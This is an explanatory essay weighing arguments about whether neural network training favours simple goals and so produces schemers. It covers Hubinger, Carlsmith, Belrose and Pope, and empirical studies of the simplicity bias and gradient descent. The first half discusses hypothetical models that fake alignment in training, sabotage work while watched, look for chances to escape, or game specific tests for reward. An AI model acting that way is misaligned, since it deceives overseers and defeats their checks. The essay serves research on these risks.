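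Suppose, for illustration, that the training objective takes 10,000 bits to write out, an accurate pointer takes 500, and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. The schemer is 450 bits simpler than the next simplest model. If the developers double the objective's complexity, the internally aligned model needs another 10,000 bits and the pointer probably gets longer too, but the schemer's goal still takes 50. Hubinger concludes that training should produce a schemer once the training objective is complex enough.

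The schemer also needs information about what the developers want, and an audience member asked whether this made it more complex. Hubinger answered by distinguishing weights from activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input. A schemer can infer what the developers want from its world model when needed, so this information appears in its activations and need not take up extra weights, although inferring it takes more computation.

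Kirk objected that this doesn't give the schemer an advantage. To work out what to do in training, the schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its world model and a way of referring to it in its plans. If all the models have the same world model, as the argument assumes, an aligned model can use a reference to that same specification as its objective. The 10,000 bits are then part of the shared world model, and the only remaining difference is between a short reference to the training objective and a short reference to gold coins. This difference need not grow as the training objective becomes more complicated.

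Hubinger's duckling suggests a partial answer, since an accurate pointer may be hard to specify. "What the developers want" could mean the reward signal in the computer, a particular person's instructions, or the purpose behind those instructions. But the schemer also needs some way to identify what training rewards. A model that isn't a schemer could use the same reference if its goal were whatever training rewards, though the developers might not want that model either. Kirk's objection removes the schemer's special advantage in simplicity, but it doesn't show that the simplest model is safe.

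The argument is also weaker when the training objective is simple. Hubinger thought in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text probably wouldn't scheme, because prediction may be an easy goal to specify. He was more worried about training on human approval, which is a much more complicated target. He put the chance of eventually producing schemers, if developers scaled up training indefinitely, at about 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments and about 70% for text prediction, but he asked people not to take these figures too seriously.

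### How much a simpler goal saves

In *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), Carlsmith tried to estimate how large the schemer's simplicity advantage could be. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, has goals, understands its own situation and has had standard training on long, realistic tasks. He gave the simplicity argument little weight.

Carlsmith's first complaint is that discussions of this argument are "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how SGD is supposed to select for it. Simplicity could mean the length of the network's algorithm when written in a language like Python, or the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to encode that algorithm. Or people may call something simple just because they already consider it probable, in which case its simplicity can't be a reason to expect it. Carlsmith mostly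 uses the number of parameters, since a network has a limited supply of them.

Simplicity could affect the outcome in two ways. A model with a simpler goal might have more parameters left for its tasks and so perform better. Or SGD might favour simplicity even between models that perform equally well. Carlsmith finds the first more convincing, because we know training selects for performance.

He then estimates the saving for a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose it uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complicated as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost is then at most

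10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters per concept.

A schemer that left such a concept out of its goal would save about a millionth of the model's capacity. Even this overstates the saving, because the schemer still has to understand honesty to fake it. It would save only the extra parameters needed to use the concept as a goal once the model has it. If the model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the simplest concept rather than an average one saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's total.

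Fifty parameters are negligible if simplicity matters only through performance. They could matter a great deal if SGD selects models as if drawing programs at random, because each extra bit then halves a model's probability. A 50-bit advantage would make the schemer about a million billion (2^50) times as likely. The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly training favours each bit of simplicity. Hubinger thinks a modest intervention might overcome a 10-bit advantage for schemers, whereas a 10,000-bit advantage might require completely different training methods. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

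Carlsmith points out that training can overcome very long odds. If there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of candidates, then 100 steps would cancel the schemers' numerical advantage. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But if schemers and non-schemers perform exactly alike, the loss won't favour non-schemers, however many steps training takes.

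Carlsmith raises other difficulties. If SGD strongly favours simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal of all, even one that had nothing to do with its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with that goal, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe. Strong pressure towards simple goals would also undermine the motive for scheming, because training would replace any goal that wasn't yet the simplest, however well the model performed. And although a preference for simplicity may help a network learn facts, since real patterns are often simple, that reason doesn't extend to goals, because there is no true goal for a simple one to match.

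Hubinger's split into three parts may be wrong. He offers it as an easy picture to analyse and doesn't claim that real models will look like it. Carlsmith notes that if a model's goals and methods are mixed together, the planning that scheming requires might need extra parameters, which would reduce or reverse the saving.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and a sincere model can skip this step. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, but he doubts that it will prevent them, because he thinks a bias towards speed makes models generalise badly. His evidence is double descent, in which error on new examples peaks at the size of the smallest network that fits the training data. He treats this network as the one a preference for speed would choose. He expects developers to move away from speed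 and towards simplicity as they look for models that generalise better. Carlsmith reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that current models don't fit their training data completely, so they may not be in the range of sizes that this evidence concerns.

Carlsmith also tried to compare how much scheming would slow a model down with how much simpler it would make the model. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, that decision uses at least 0.1% of the schemer's sequential computation. He generously estimated that the added simplicity would save 0.0001% of the parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times as large, and he concludes that the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the advantage in simplicity. A model would need even more computation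 if it kept checking whether it could safely escape, or if it secretly sabotaged its work while people were watching for sabotage.

The two percentages measure different things, and nobody has established how much performance a model loses from 0.1% less computation or 0.0001% fewer parameters. Carlsmith calls the comparison initial and hazy. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning. If it writes a chain of reasoning with 500,000 sequential steps, ten steps are only 0.002% of the total. He suspects that both effects may be too small to matter compared with chance factors such as when the developers stop training.

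Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming harder by putting models under time pressure or making them plan in writing that people can read. Hubinger similarly thought that rewarding short written reasoning might discourage deception on easy inputs, where the model has a quick honest answer. He expected it to help much less on hard inputs, which need long reasoning anyway.

### Counting schemers

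Hubinger introduced his simplicity argument by counting. There is roughly one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, since Pascal can care about almost anything. Carlsmith distinguishes two arguments that start from this observation. In what he calls the strict counting argument, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so SGD will probably select a schemer. This assumes that SGD is equally likely to select each model. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants, which works poorly if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food.

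Carlsmith does find what he calls the hazy counting argument persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so unless we have good reason to think training will avoid all of them, we should take the possibility seriously. This is an argument from uncertainty and doesn't depend on SGD having any particular bias. Carlsmith says it moves him towards agnosticism rather than conviction about what SGD favours. Evidence that networks favour simple functions therefore bears on the argument only indirectly, by reducing our ignorance about what training selects.

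In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. If 992 questions are in the training set, the number of functions that answer all of those correctly is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

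Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the other questions. If we went by the number of functions alone, we would conclude that a trained network has almost certainly memorised its training examples and learned nothing about addition. But the networks that Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained on this task generalised.

Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set and badly elsewhere. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close to it in weight space.

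Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. It makes the probability of scheming 50% if we divide them into "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't", but nearly 100% if we list individual goals. They think the hazy argument implicitly relies on the same rule. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

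### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that his critics had wrongly counted functions. He said that he had never meant to do so, and that a valid argument counts the algorithms that could produce a function. Another commenter gave the example of a network that can hold a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table that memorises the training data takes up half of this and leaves 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 programs contain the table. A general rule that takes up only a kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^3,992,000 times as many programs contain the rule. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalise, which is what happens.

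Someone else in the discussion argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same when the count is over programs. A program that ends with "the goal is" and takes its goal from whatever bits come next is short, because it doesn't specify a goal, yet it covers a huge number of goals. This also weakens Carlsmith's objection about hydrogen. If SGD samples programs in proportion to their probability instead of always taking the simplest, a schemer could end up with any of a vast number of goals.

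This reply justifies counting as a method, but it doesn't show that more weight settings produce scheming than honesty. Belrose answered that this is an empirical claim and could easily be false. The free bits also add to the count of schemers only if almost any goal, combined with the rest of the network, produces competent scheming. Belrose suggested doing the count with the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that very wide networks compute when their weights are random, and had not seen anyone use it to make a counting argument for scheming. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of count, but said it was hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a high-level property like deception.

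Belrose also doubted that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, apart from its weights and the function it computes. If there isn't, we can't count networks by algorithm. Experiments by Méloux and colleagues on small Boolean networks give this doubt some support, since several algorithms passed the standard tests on the same network, but the tests may just be too weak. Even if Belrose is right, we could still compare schemers and sincere models by function instead of algorithm. The two behave differently once the schemer has a real chance to gain power, so they compute different functions if we include inputs from outside training. We could ask how much of the weight space computes each kind of function, though we would need to know how random weights behave on such inputs.

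Another commenter argued that overfitting is a misleading comparison because researchers had already found techniques to prevent it. Early attempts at training networks probably did overfit, and early attempts at training advanced AI might produce schemers for the same reason. This is a fair warning against treating success with a solved problem as evidence about an unsolved one. But the techniques can't fully explain why networks generalise, because in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an image classifier generalised almost as well without weight decay as with it. Researchers had, however, also found the architecture and training settings by trial and error.

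Belrose and Pope also objected to the idea that a network contains a goal at all. They expect networks to learn many rules of thumb that apply in different circumstances, and they regard a goal as our way of summarising the resulting behaviour. They also argue that even an explicit internal objective might not produce scheming. In their example, a hospital system generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it generates enough plans, it may find a bad one that the classifier mistakenly rates highly, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital, because training on ordinary medical records wouldn't lead the classifier to rate blackmail especially highly. The example doesn't rule out scheming in a system that understands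 its own situation and can plan over long periods, the kind Carlsmith and Hubinger had in mind.

### Selection by consequences

The behavioural selection model is a later approach that predicts what AI systems will want by looking at the effects of their actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it with a causal graph in which a "cognitive pattern" inside a model influences the model's actions, which affect its reward and what its developers think of it. These in turn affect whether the pattern survives into the deployed system. To predict which patterns will survive, we ask which ones produce the actions that training selects for.

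Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face. At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training, but they could have very different consequences in deployment. If a model cheats on its tasks in pursuit of reward, a more capable version might look for entirely new ways to get it, which is less likely if the cheating comes from a kludge.

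This explanation relies on selection for behaviour rather than on simplicity, so it can't distinguish between the three, which behave alike. Something else has to decide between them, and a simplicity bias is one candidate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* instead emphasises influences that the model leaves out, including an AI system's own reflection on its aims and, in future, a kind of cultural evolution as systems communicate and remember more. If those influences dominate, even an exact measurement of SGD's simplicity bias would not be enough to predict a deployed system's goals.

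## Measurements of randomly sampled networks, and how far gradient descent departs from them

Several arguments for learned search and hidden goals rest on the claim that training tends to find the function that the largest share of weight settings computes. To test part of this claim, researchers draw a network's weights at random, record which function the untrained network computes, and repeat this millions of times. The frequency of each function gives an estimate of the network's prior over functions. They can then train the same architecture and check whether gradient descent finds the functions that the prior makes likely.

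### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. A ReLU unit passes on its total input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so any function of them can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output per combination. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

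If every function were equally likely, a sample of 10^8 random networks would contain about 10^−23 matching pairs on average. In other words, we would never expect to see the same function twice, and a single repeat would already be strong evidence of a bias. In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, in samples of up to 10^10 networks, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on:

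P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89 r),

where r is the function's rank. On this fit the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws. The formula has no adjustable numbers, since the 89 follows from how many functions there are. If it holds all the way down the list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although no sample could reach the rare end to check. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

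The next question was whether the common functions are simple. A general result about input-output maps, which two of the same researchers had published with Kamaludin Dingle, gives a ceiling on the probability of each output:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound. The result applies to maps that are easy to describe, nonlinear, and send many inputs to the same output. The map from a network's weights to the function it computes meets these conditions.

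The experiment used a count based on Lempel-Ziv compression for K. The method scans the 128-bit string and starts a new word whenever it meets a sequence it can't copy from earlier in the string. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward scan, times log2(128) = 7. A string that splits into 12 words in both directions scores 84, and a string of all zeros scores 7 by definition. Listing the 128 combinations in another order changes the score, even though the function stays the same.

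Every function with a high probability had a low complexity score. The ceiling also allows simple functions with low probabilities, but the theory implies that a randomly drawn function will usually lie close to the ceiling. The same pattern appeared in a larger network, a four-layer image classifier labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Counting repeats is infeasible for this network, because even two classes allow 2^1,000 labellings. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, the mathematical description of very wide random networks that Belrose later suggested for counting schemers. They also used a different complexity measure, which estimates how many images lie close to a boundary between classes.

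In the Boolean experiments, no function combined a high probability with a high Lempel-Ziv score. Some should have if random networks favoured short programs of every kind. A short program can produce a string with no visible pattern, such as the digits of π, and Lempel-Ziv compression would score that string as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the absence of such functions unsurprising, since networks presumably can't predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. So the measured bias is towards functions with repetitive output tables. It may not extend to functions that are simple only because a short program can compute them, which matters for the argument about learned search. The test is weak, though, because for strings of only 128 bits the length of the shortest program can depend more on the programming language than on the string.

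### A bias that can be proved

The ceiling describes what a bias would look like if a network had one. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the simplest network, the perceptron, does have a bias. It has no hidden layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size, then the number of input combinations, out of 2^n, that receive the answer 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1.

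The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Suppose there are two input bits, with weights of size 1 and 2. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for three inputs, 10, 01 and 11. With weights −1 and 2 it outputs 1 for two inputs, with 1 and −2 for one, and with −1 and −2 for none. The four choices of sign are equally likely, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 are too. The possible counts are also equally likely for any other number of input bits.

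With seven inputs, each count from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function answers 0 to everything, so it gets the whole 1/128, whereas a uniform draw from all functions would give it 1/2^128. The perceptron can express seven functions that answer 1 exactly once, and they get 1/896 each on average. It can presumably express far more functions that answer 1 about half the time, and these have to share the same small amounts. The random draw therefore favours individual functions whose answers are lopsided. The measure of this is entropy,

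H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p),

where p is the fraction of combinations with the answer 1. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are evenly split.

Lopsided functions are simple in a definite sense. Suppose a function answers 1 to just three of the 128 combinations. We can write it as "this combination, or that one, or that one", spelling out each combination as seven conditions joined by AND. Logicians call a formula of this kind, an OR of several ANDs, a disjunctive normal form. This one needs 18 ANDs and two ORs. In general, if t is the number of combinations with the answer 1, Mingard and colleagues show that the shortest formula has fewer than

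2 × n × min(t, 2^n − t)

connectives, which is 42 in the example.

But this formula is just a list of exceptions. It is short because there are only three, and would be equally short if they had nothing in common. A network could therefore have a provable simplicity bias of this sort without any tendency to learn general rules, let alone a search procedure.

The measured bias favours simple functions as well as low-entropy ones. The two properties can differ, since a function whose answers alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 down the table is very simple but has the highest possible entropy. Among perceptron functions with the same number of 1s, and so the same entropy, the simpler ones often came up more frequently, though the strength of this effect depended on how the experimenters drew the weights. The paper also proves that, in the limit of very wide layers, the bias towards low entropy grows with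 each added layer of ReLU units.

### Weakening the bias

Random networks are biased towards simple functions, and trained networks generalise, but this doesn't show that the bias causes the generalisation. Some other property of networks might be responsible. To find out, one would have to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it, but the bias is hard to change in ReLU networks.

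Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, got round this by replacing the ReLU units with tanh units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve. When the random initial weights of a deep tanh network have a small spread, the signals from two slightly different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. Above a certain spread, the network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences grow at every layer and the outputs for neighbouring inputs become almost unrelated. In networks with ten layers of 40 units, the simplicity bias weakened as the standard deviation of the initial weights rose from 1 to 8.

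They then trained networks of both kinds from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 input combinations until every answer was correct, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias most often learned a simpler one. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner with no bias picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples, and gets about half of the remaining answers wrong.

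What is surprising is that the weaker bias was still enormous. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves at the same rate, the two effects cancel:

number of functions × probability of each ≈ 2^K × 2^−K = 1.

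The total probability is then about the same at every level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at a standard deviation of 1. With a slightly weaker bias, where each function's probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), the total grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely.

For these small networks, this settles whether simple functions are more likely as a group or only individually, which counting free bits had left open. In the ordinary regime, neither simple nor complex functions have much of an advantage as a group. Random sampling can produce functions of every complexity, and the training data then eliminate the ones that don't fit.

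In another experiment, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target function. Raising the limit further made an unbiased learner steadily worse, because it left in more wrong functions that fitted the examples. It made almost no difference to the network with the stronger simplicity bias, which rarely found complex functions anyway.

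The pattern also held for images. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors on new images as the spread of the initial weights or the number of layers increased. For these networks, the prior over complexity could be estimated only for a crude measure, and the system was too large for the fuller calculation that is possible with Boolean functions.

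### Predicting the trained network from the prior and the data

That calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the chance of the observed data. A function that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 4% chance of fitting them all, and one that is wrong 20% of the time has less than one chance in a million. Grouping functions by complexity gives

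P(K after training) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the measured prior. The second factor is an average over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors, because the best candidates at each level outweigh the rest.

Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with the functions that trained networks computed, using 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training set. The prediction reproduced the main features of the distribution for three target functions, several training set sizes, and both the stronger and the weaker bias. Using one function or 50 at each level instead of five made little difference. The formula does not include the training method, so its success suggests that gradient descent had little influence of its own on which functions the networks learned.

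The calculation explains why networks with a given prior do well on simple targets. It also predicts how complex the learned function will be, but only if the target function is already known, because working out ε(K) requires comparing other functions with the target. This seriously limits its use as a forecast, since people usually train a network because nobody can write the target down.

### A preferred complexity that may not suit the task

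The contrast between the ordered and chaotic networks suggests that "simplicity bias" is a special case of something broader. Teney and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that before any training, the overwhelming majority of weight settings compute functions of a complexity characteristic of the architecture. That complexity is often low, but it depends on particular design choices. In Mingard's experiments, changing the activation function and the initial spread of the weights was enough to raise it.

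A low preferred complexity helps when the target function is simple, but not when it is complex. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that, averaged over every possible target function, all learners do equally badly, however strong their bias, if they have one. Mingard and colleagues made the handwritten-digit task more complex by replacing a quarter or a half of the labels with wrong ones. The advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank as more labels were corrupted. They also note that an even stronger bias could do harm, because networks would have trouble finding complex functions when the task requires them, but they had no way to strengthen the bias and test this.

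"Training favours simplicity" is therefore too general a premise for predicting what a large system will learn. One has to measure the complexity that the particular architecture is biased towards, then compare it with the complexity the task requires.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

Bayes' rule describes an imaginary procedure that draws random weights until the network fits the training data. Gradient descent starts from one random draw and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training loss. There is no obvious reason why the two should produce the same functions with the same probabilities.

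Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison on their seven-input task. They trained networks on 118 of the 128 input combinations, which left 2^10 = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten. For each function that training found, they compared its frequency with the probability that the Gaussian process assigned to it. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. This test is more demanding than comparing error rates because it depends on which particular answers a network gives.

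Ordinary SGD failed to fit the training data on this task, so the comparison used Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, and a version of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The calculation also required choosing how widely to spread the random weights, and the agreement was much worse with a narrower spread. In separate experiments on images, the weights of trained networks varied much less than the random weights in the calculation. The paper suggests this may be a sign that SGD finds better solutions than random sampling would.

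In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis published a broader comparison, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They reported that the two sets of probabilities match to a first approximation across many data sets and architectures. They think the prior mostly explains why large networks generalise at all, but that the details of training may help explain why one well-designed network does a few percentage points better than another. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* is more sceptical, pointing out that the 2021 argument depends on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers, that real networks don't satisfy.

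### The volume hypothesis

Sampling real networks of finite size, and keeping only those that fit the training data, avoids those assumptions. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which states that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that don't. If this is right, gradient descent finds good solutions mainly because they occupy so much of the weight space, and any bias of gradient descent itself is secondary.

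Two later studies reached opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check, drawing random weights until the network classified every training example correctly. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang's more favourable results to how the earlier experiments initialised the weights and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, most weight settings with low training loss performed about as well on new data as those found by carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one example, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

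*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that Peleg and Hein used much smaller training sets than Yang. Guess and check quickly becomes impossible as examples are added. A network that guessed at random between two classes would get all 32 examples right about once in 2^32 (four billion) tries, and with ten classes about once in 10^32. The simplicity bias improves these odds, but Peleg and Hein still couldn't go beyond 32 examples and two classes. Perhaps random sampling does worse than gradient descent with little data and catches up as the data grow.

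To examine the range in between, the 2026 study used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. The aim was to estimate how many of them have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. The researchers did this with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, which goes as follows:

1. Start with the guess that all combinations of the two accuracies are equally common.
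2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and measure the new accuracies.
3. If the current estimate says that the new combination is rarer than the old one, accept the change. If it says that the new combination is, for example, ten times as common, accept with a probability of one in ten.
4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor, which starts at about 2.7. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
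5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would spend the same amount of time at every combination, however rare, so it can measure combinations that random sampling would never hit. But this takes a lot of computing. The longest runs took more than 900 million steps for each of several parallel walks and lasted 645 hours.

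Randomly sampling networks that classify every training example correctly would almost always give a test accuracy near the most common one among them. The study compared this most common accuracy with the accuracy of gradient descent on the same architectures. It used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), two collections of small images in ten classes each. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of random sampling first and of gradient descent second, in per cent.

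| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

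For the base network on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600. The study repeated the comparison with gradient descent on small batches, bringing the total to 12 comparisons. The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every comparison, but in four it grew again between 300 and 600. It never closed, and the smallest gap at 600 examples was 5.4 points.

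Random sampling does much better than guessing, which would score 10%. With 600 examples, random sampling alone puts the base network 65 points above chance on MNIST, compared with 78.5 for gradient descent. With 30 examples, the figures are 18.5 and 48.7. The architecture's share of the generalisation therefore rises with more data, from less than half to most of it, and gradient descent supplies the rest.

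The accuracy gap between random sampling and gradient descent has to shrink as both approach 100%, so comparing errors is also useful. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 training examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio rises with more examples for all three networks on MNIST but falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The claim that gradient descent loses its advantage as data accumulate is therefore less certain than the accuracy gap alone would suggest, and 600 examples is still tiny by modern standards. The study also warns that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

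One finding does suggest that the outcome becomes more predictable with more data. Among networks that fit the training set, the range of test accuracies narrowed as the set grew, in every architecture and for both image collections. With 30 examples, networks that fit the training set perfectly can still differ widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent reliably reaches unusually accurate ones. The possible accuracies vary less with 600 examples.

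Hubinger leaned towards low path dependence partly because of experiments that compare gradient descent with random sampling. The newer measurements give that view only qualified support, because they show a large contribution from the architecture but also one from training that persists at every size tested by this method.

### How much of the starting point survives training

Another way to study path dependence is to change the start of training and see whether the change still has an effect at the end. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, did this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random initial weights by 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, kept everything else the same, and trained ten networks at each scale. They say a training procedure has initialization memory if the average test accuracy after training still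 depends on the scale.

With ordinary SGD and small steps, the result depended heavily on the starting scale. A nine-layer network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 rounds instead of 300 barely changed the difference. Adam and two related methods reduced it to between 4 and 5 points with the same data and initial step size. Larger steps and weight decay could also remove SGD's dependence on the starting scale. Under a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, the difference was 0.0 points and the accuracy was 94.2%.

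The reason is easiest to see in a network with two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose the correct output equals the input, so any pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. If gradient descent takes extremely small steps, a² − b² never changes. A network that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1. A network that starts at a = 3 and b = 0 ends at about a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both networks then compute the same function, but their weights differ because they started with different values of a² − b².

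Weight decay shrinks a² − b² steadily towards zero, and the random jumps of SGD with larger steps also wear it away. Das and colleagues therefore measure training by accumulated regularisation instead of the number of rounds. For weight decay the relevant quantity is

decay strength × sum of all the step sizes.

When this quantity was about 0.9 in the experiments, the accuracies still differed by 17.4 points across starting scales. At about 4.7, they differed by less than one point. For SGD without decay, the quantity is the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. Squaring a small step makes it much smaller, which explains why thousands of extra rounds had so little effect.

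Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the untrained network, because the training recipe that erased the effect of the initial weights' scale also generalised best. This seems to contradict the Bayesian picture, and it does raise a doubt about one piece of evidence for it. Mingard's image experiments used small steps and stopped as soon as the network fitted the training set, which are close to the conditions under which the effect of the initial scale persists. Larger initial weights may have harmed those networks by changing how training proceeded as well as by weakening the prior.

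Two facts limit this conclusion. First, the nine-layer networks that started from the largest weights and trained with small SGD steps still averaged 58.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so something other than a good training recipe was already producing a lot of generalisation. Second, the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and cancels much of the effect of larger weights. Changing the weight scale in such a network probably affects its prior over functions much less than it did in Mingard's tanh networks. It mainly changes how far a step of a given size moves the network. The experiment may therefore show that training removes the effect of the initial weight size without showing that it removes an initial preference for simple functions.

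A difference of 0.0 points also doesn't mean that the networks became the same. The measure averages over ten random starts before comparing scales. Two networks that both score 94.2% each misclassify 580 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, and these could be the same photographs or entirely different ones. Das and colleagues point to several studies in which the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, affected language models, both in initial training and in later fine-tuning for a particular task. The title of one of these studies (Tong and colleagues, 2026) claims that fingerprints can reveal which seed a large language model was trained from. If so, some trace of the starting point survives in systems much larger than the ones in these experiments, though that trace may not affect how a model behaves.

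### What a table of answers leaves out

Most of these results predict average error, the coarsest of the four levels, or how complex a learned function will be. The comparison of individual functions by Valle Pérez and colleagues reaches the second level, because it assigns probabilities to a network's answers on inputs it hasn't seen. None reaches the third level, because all of these experiments identify a network only by its answers, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. For example, the two-weight networks that end at (1, 1) and (3.02, 0.33) would count as the same function.

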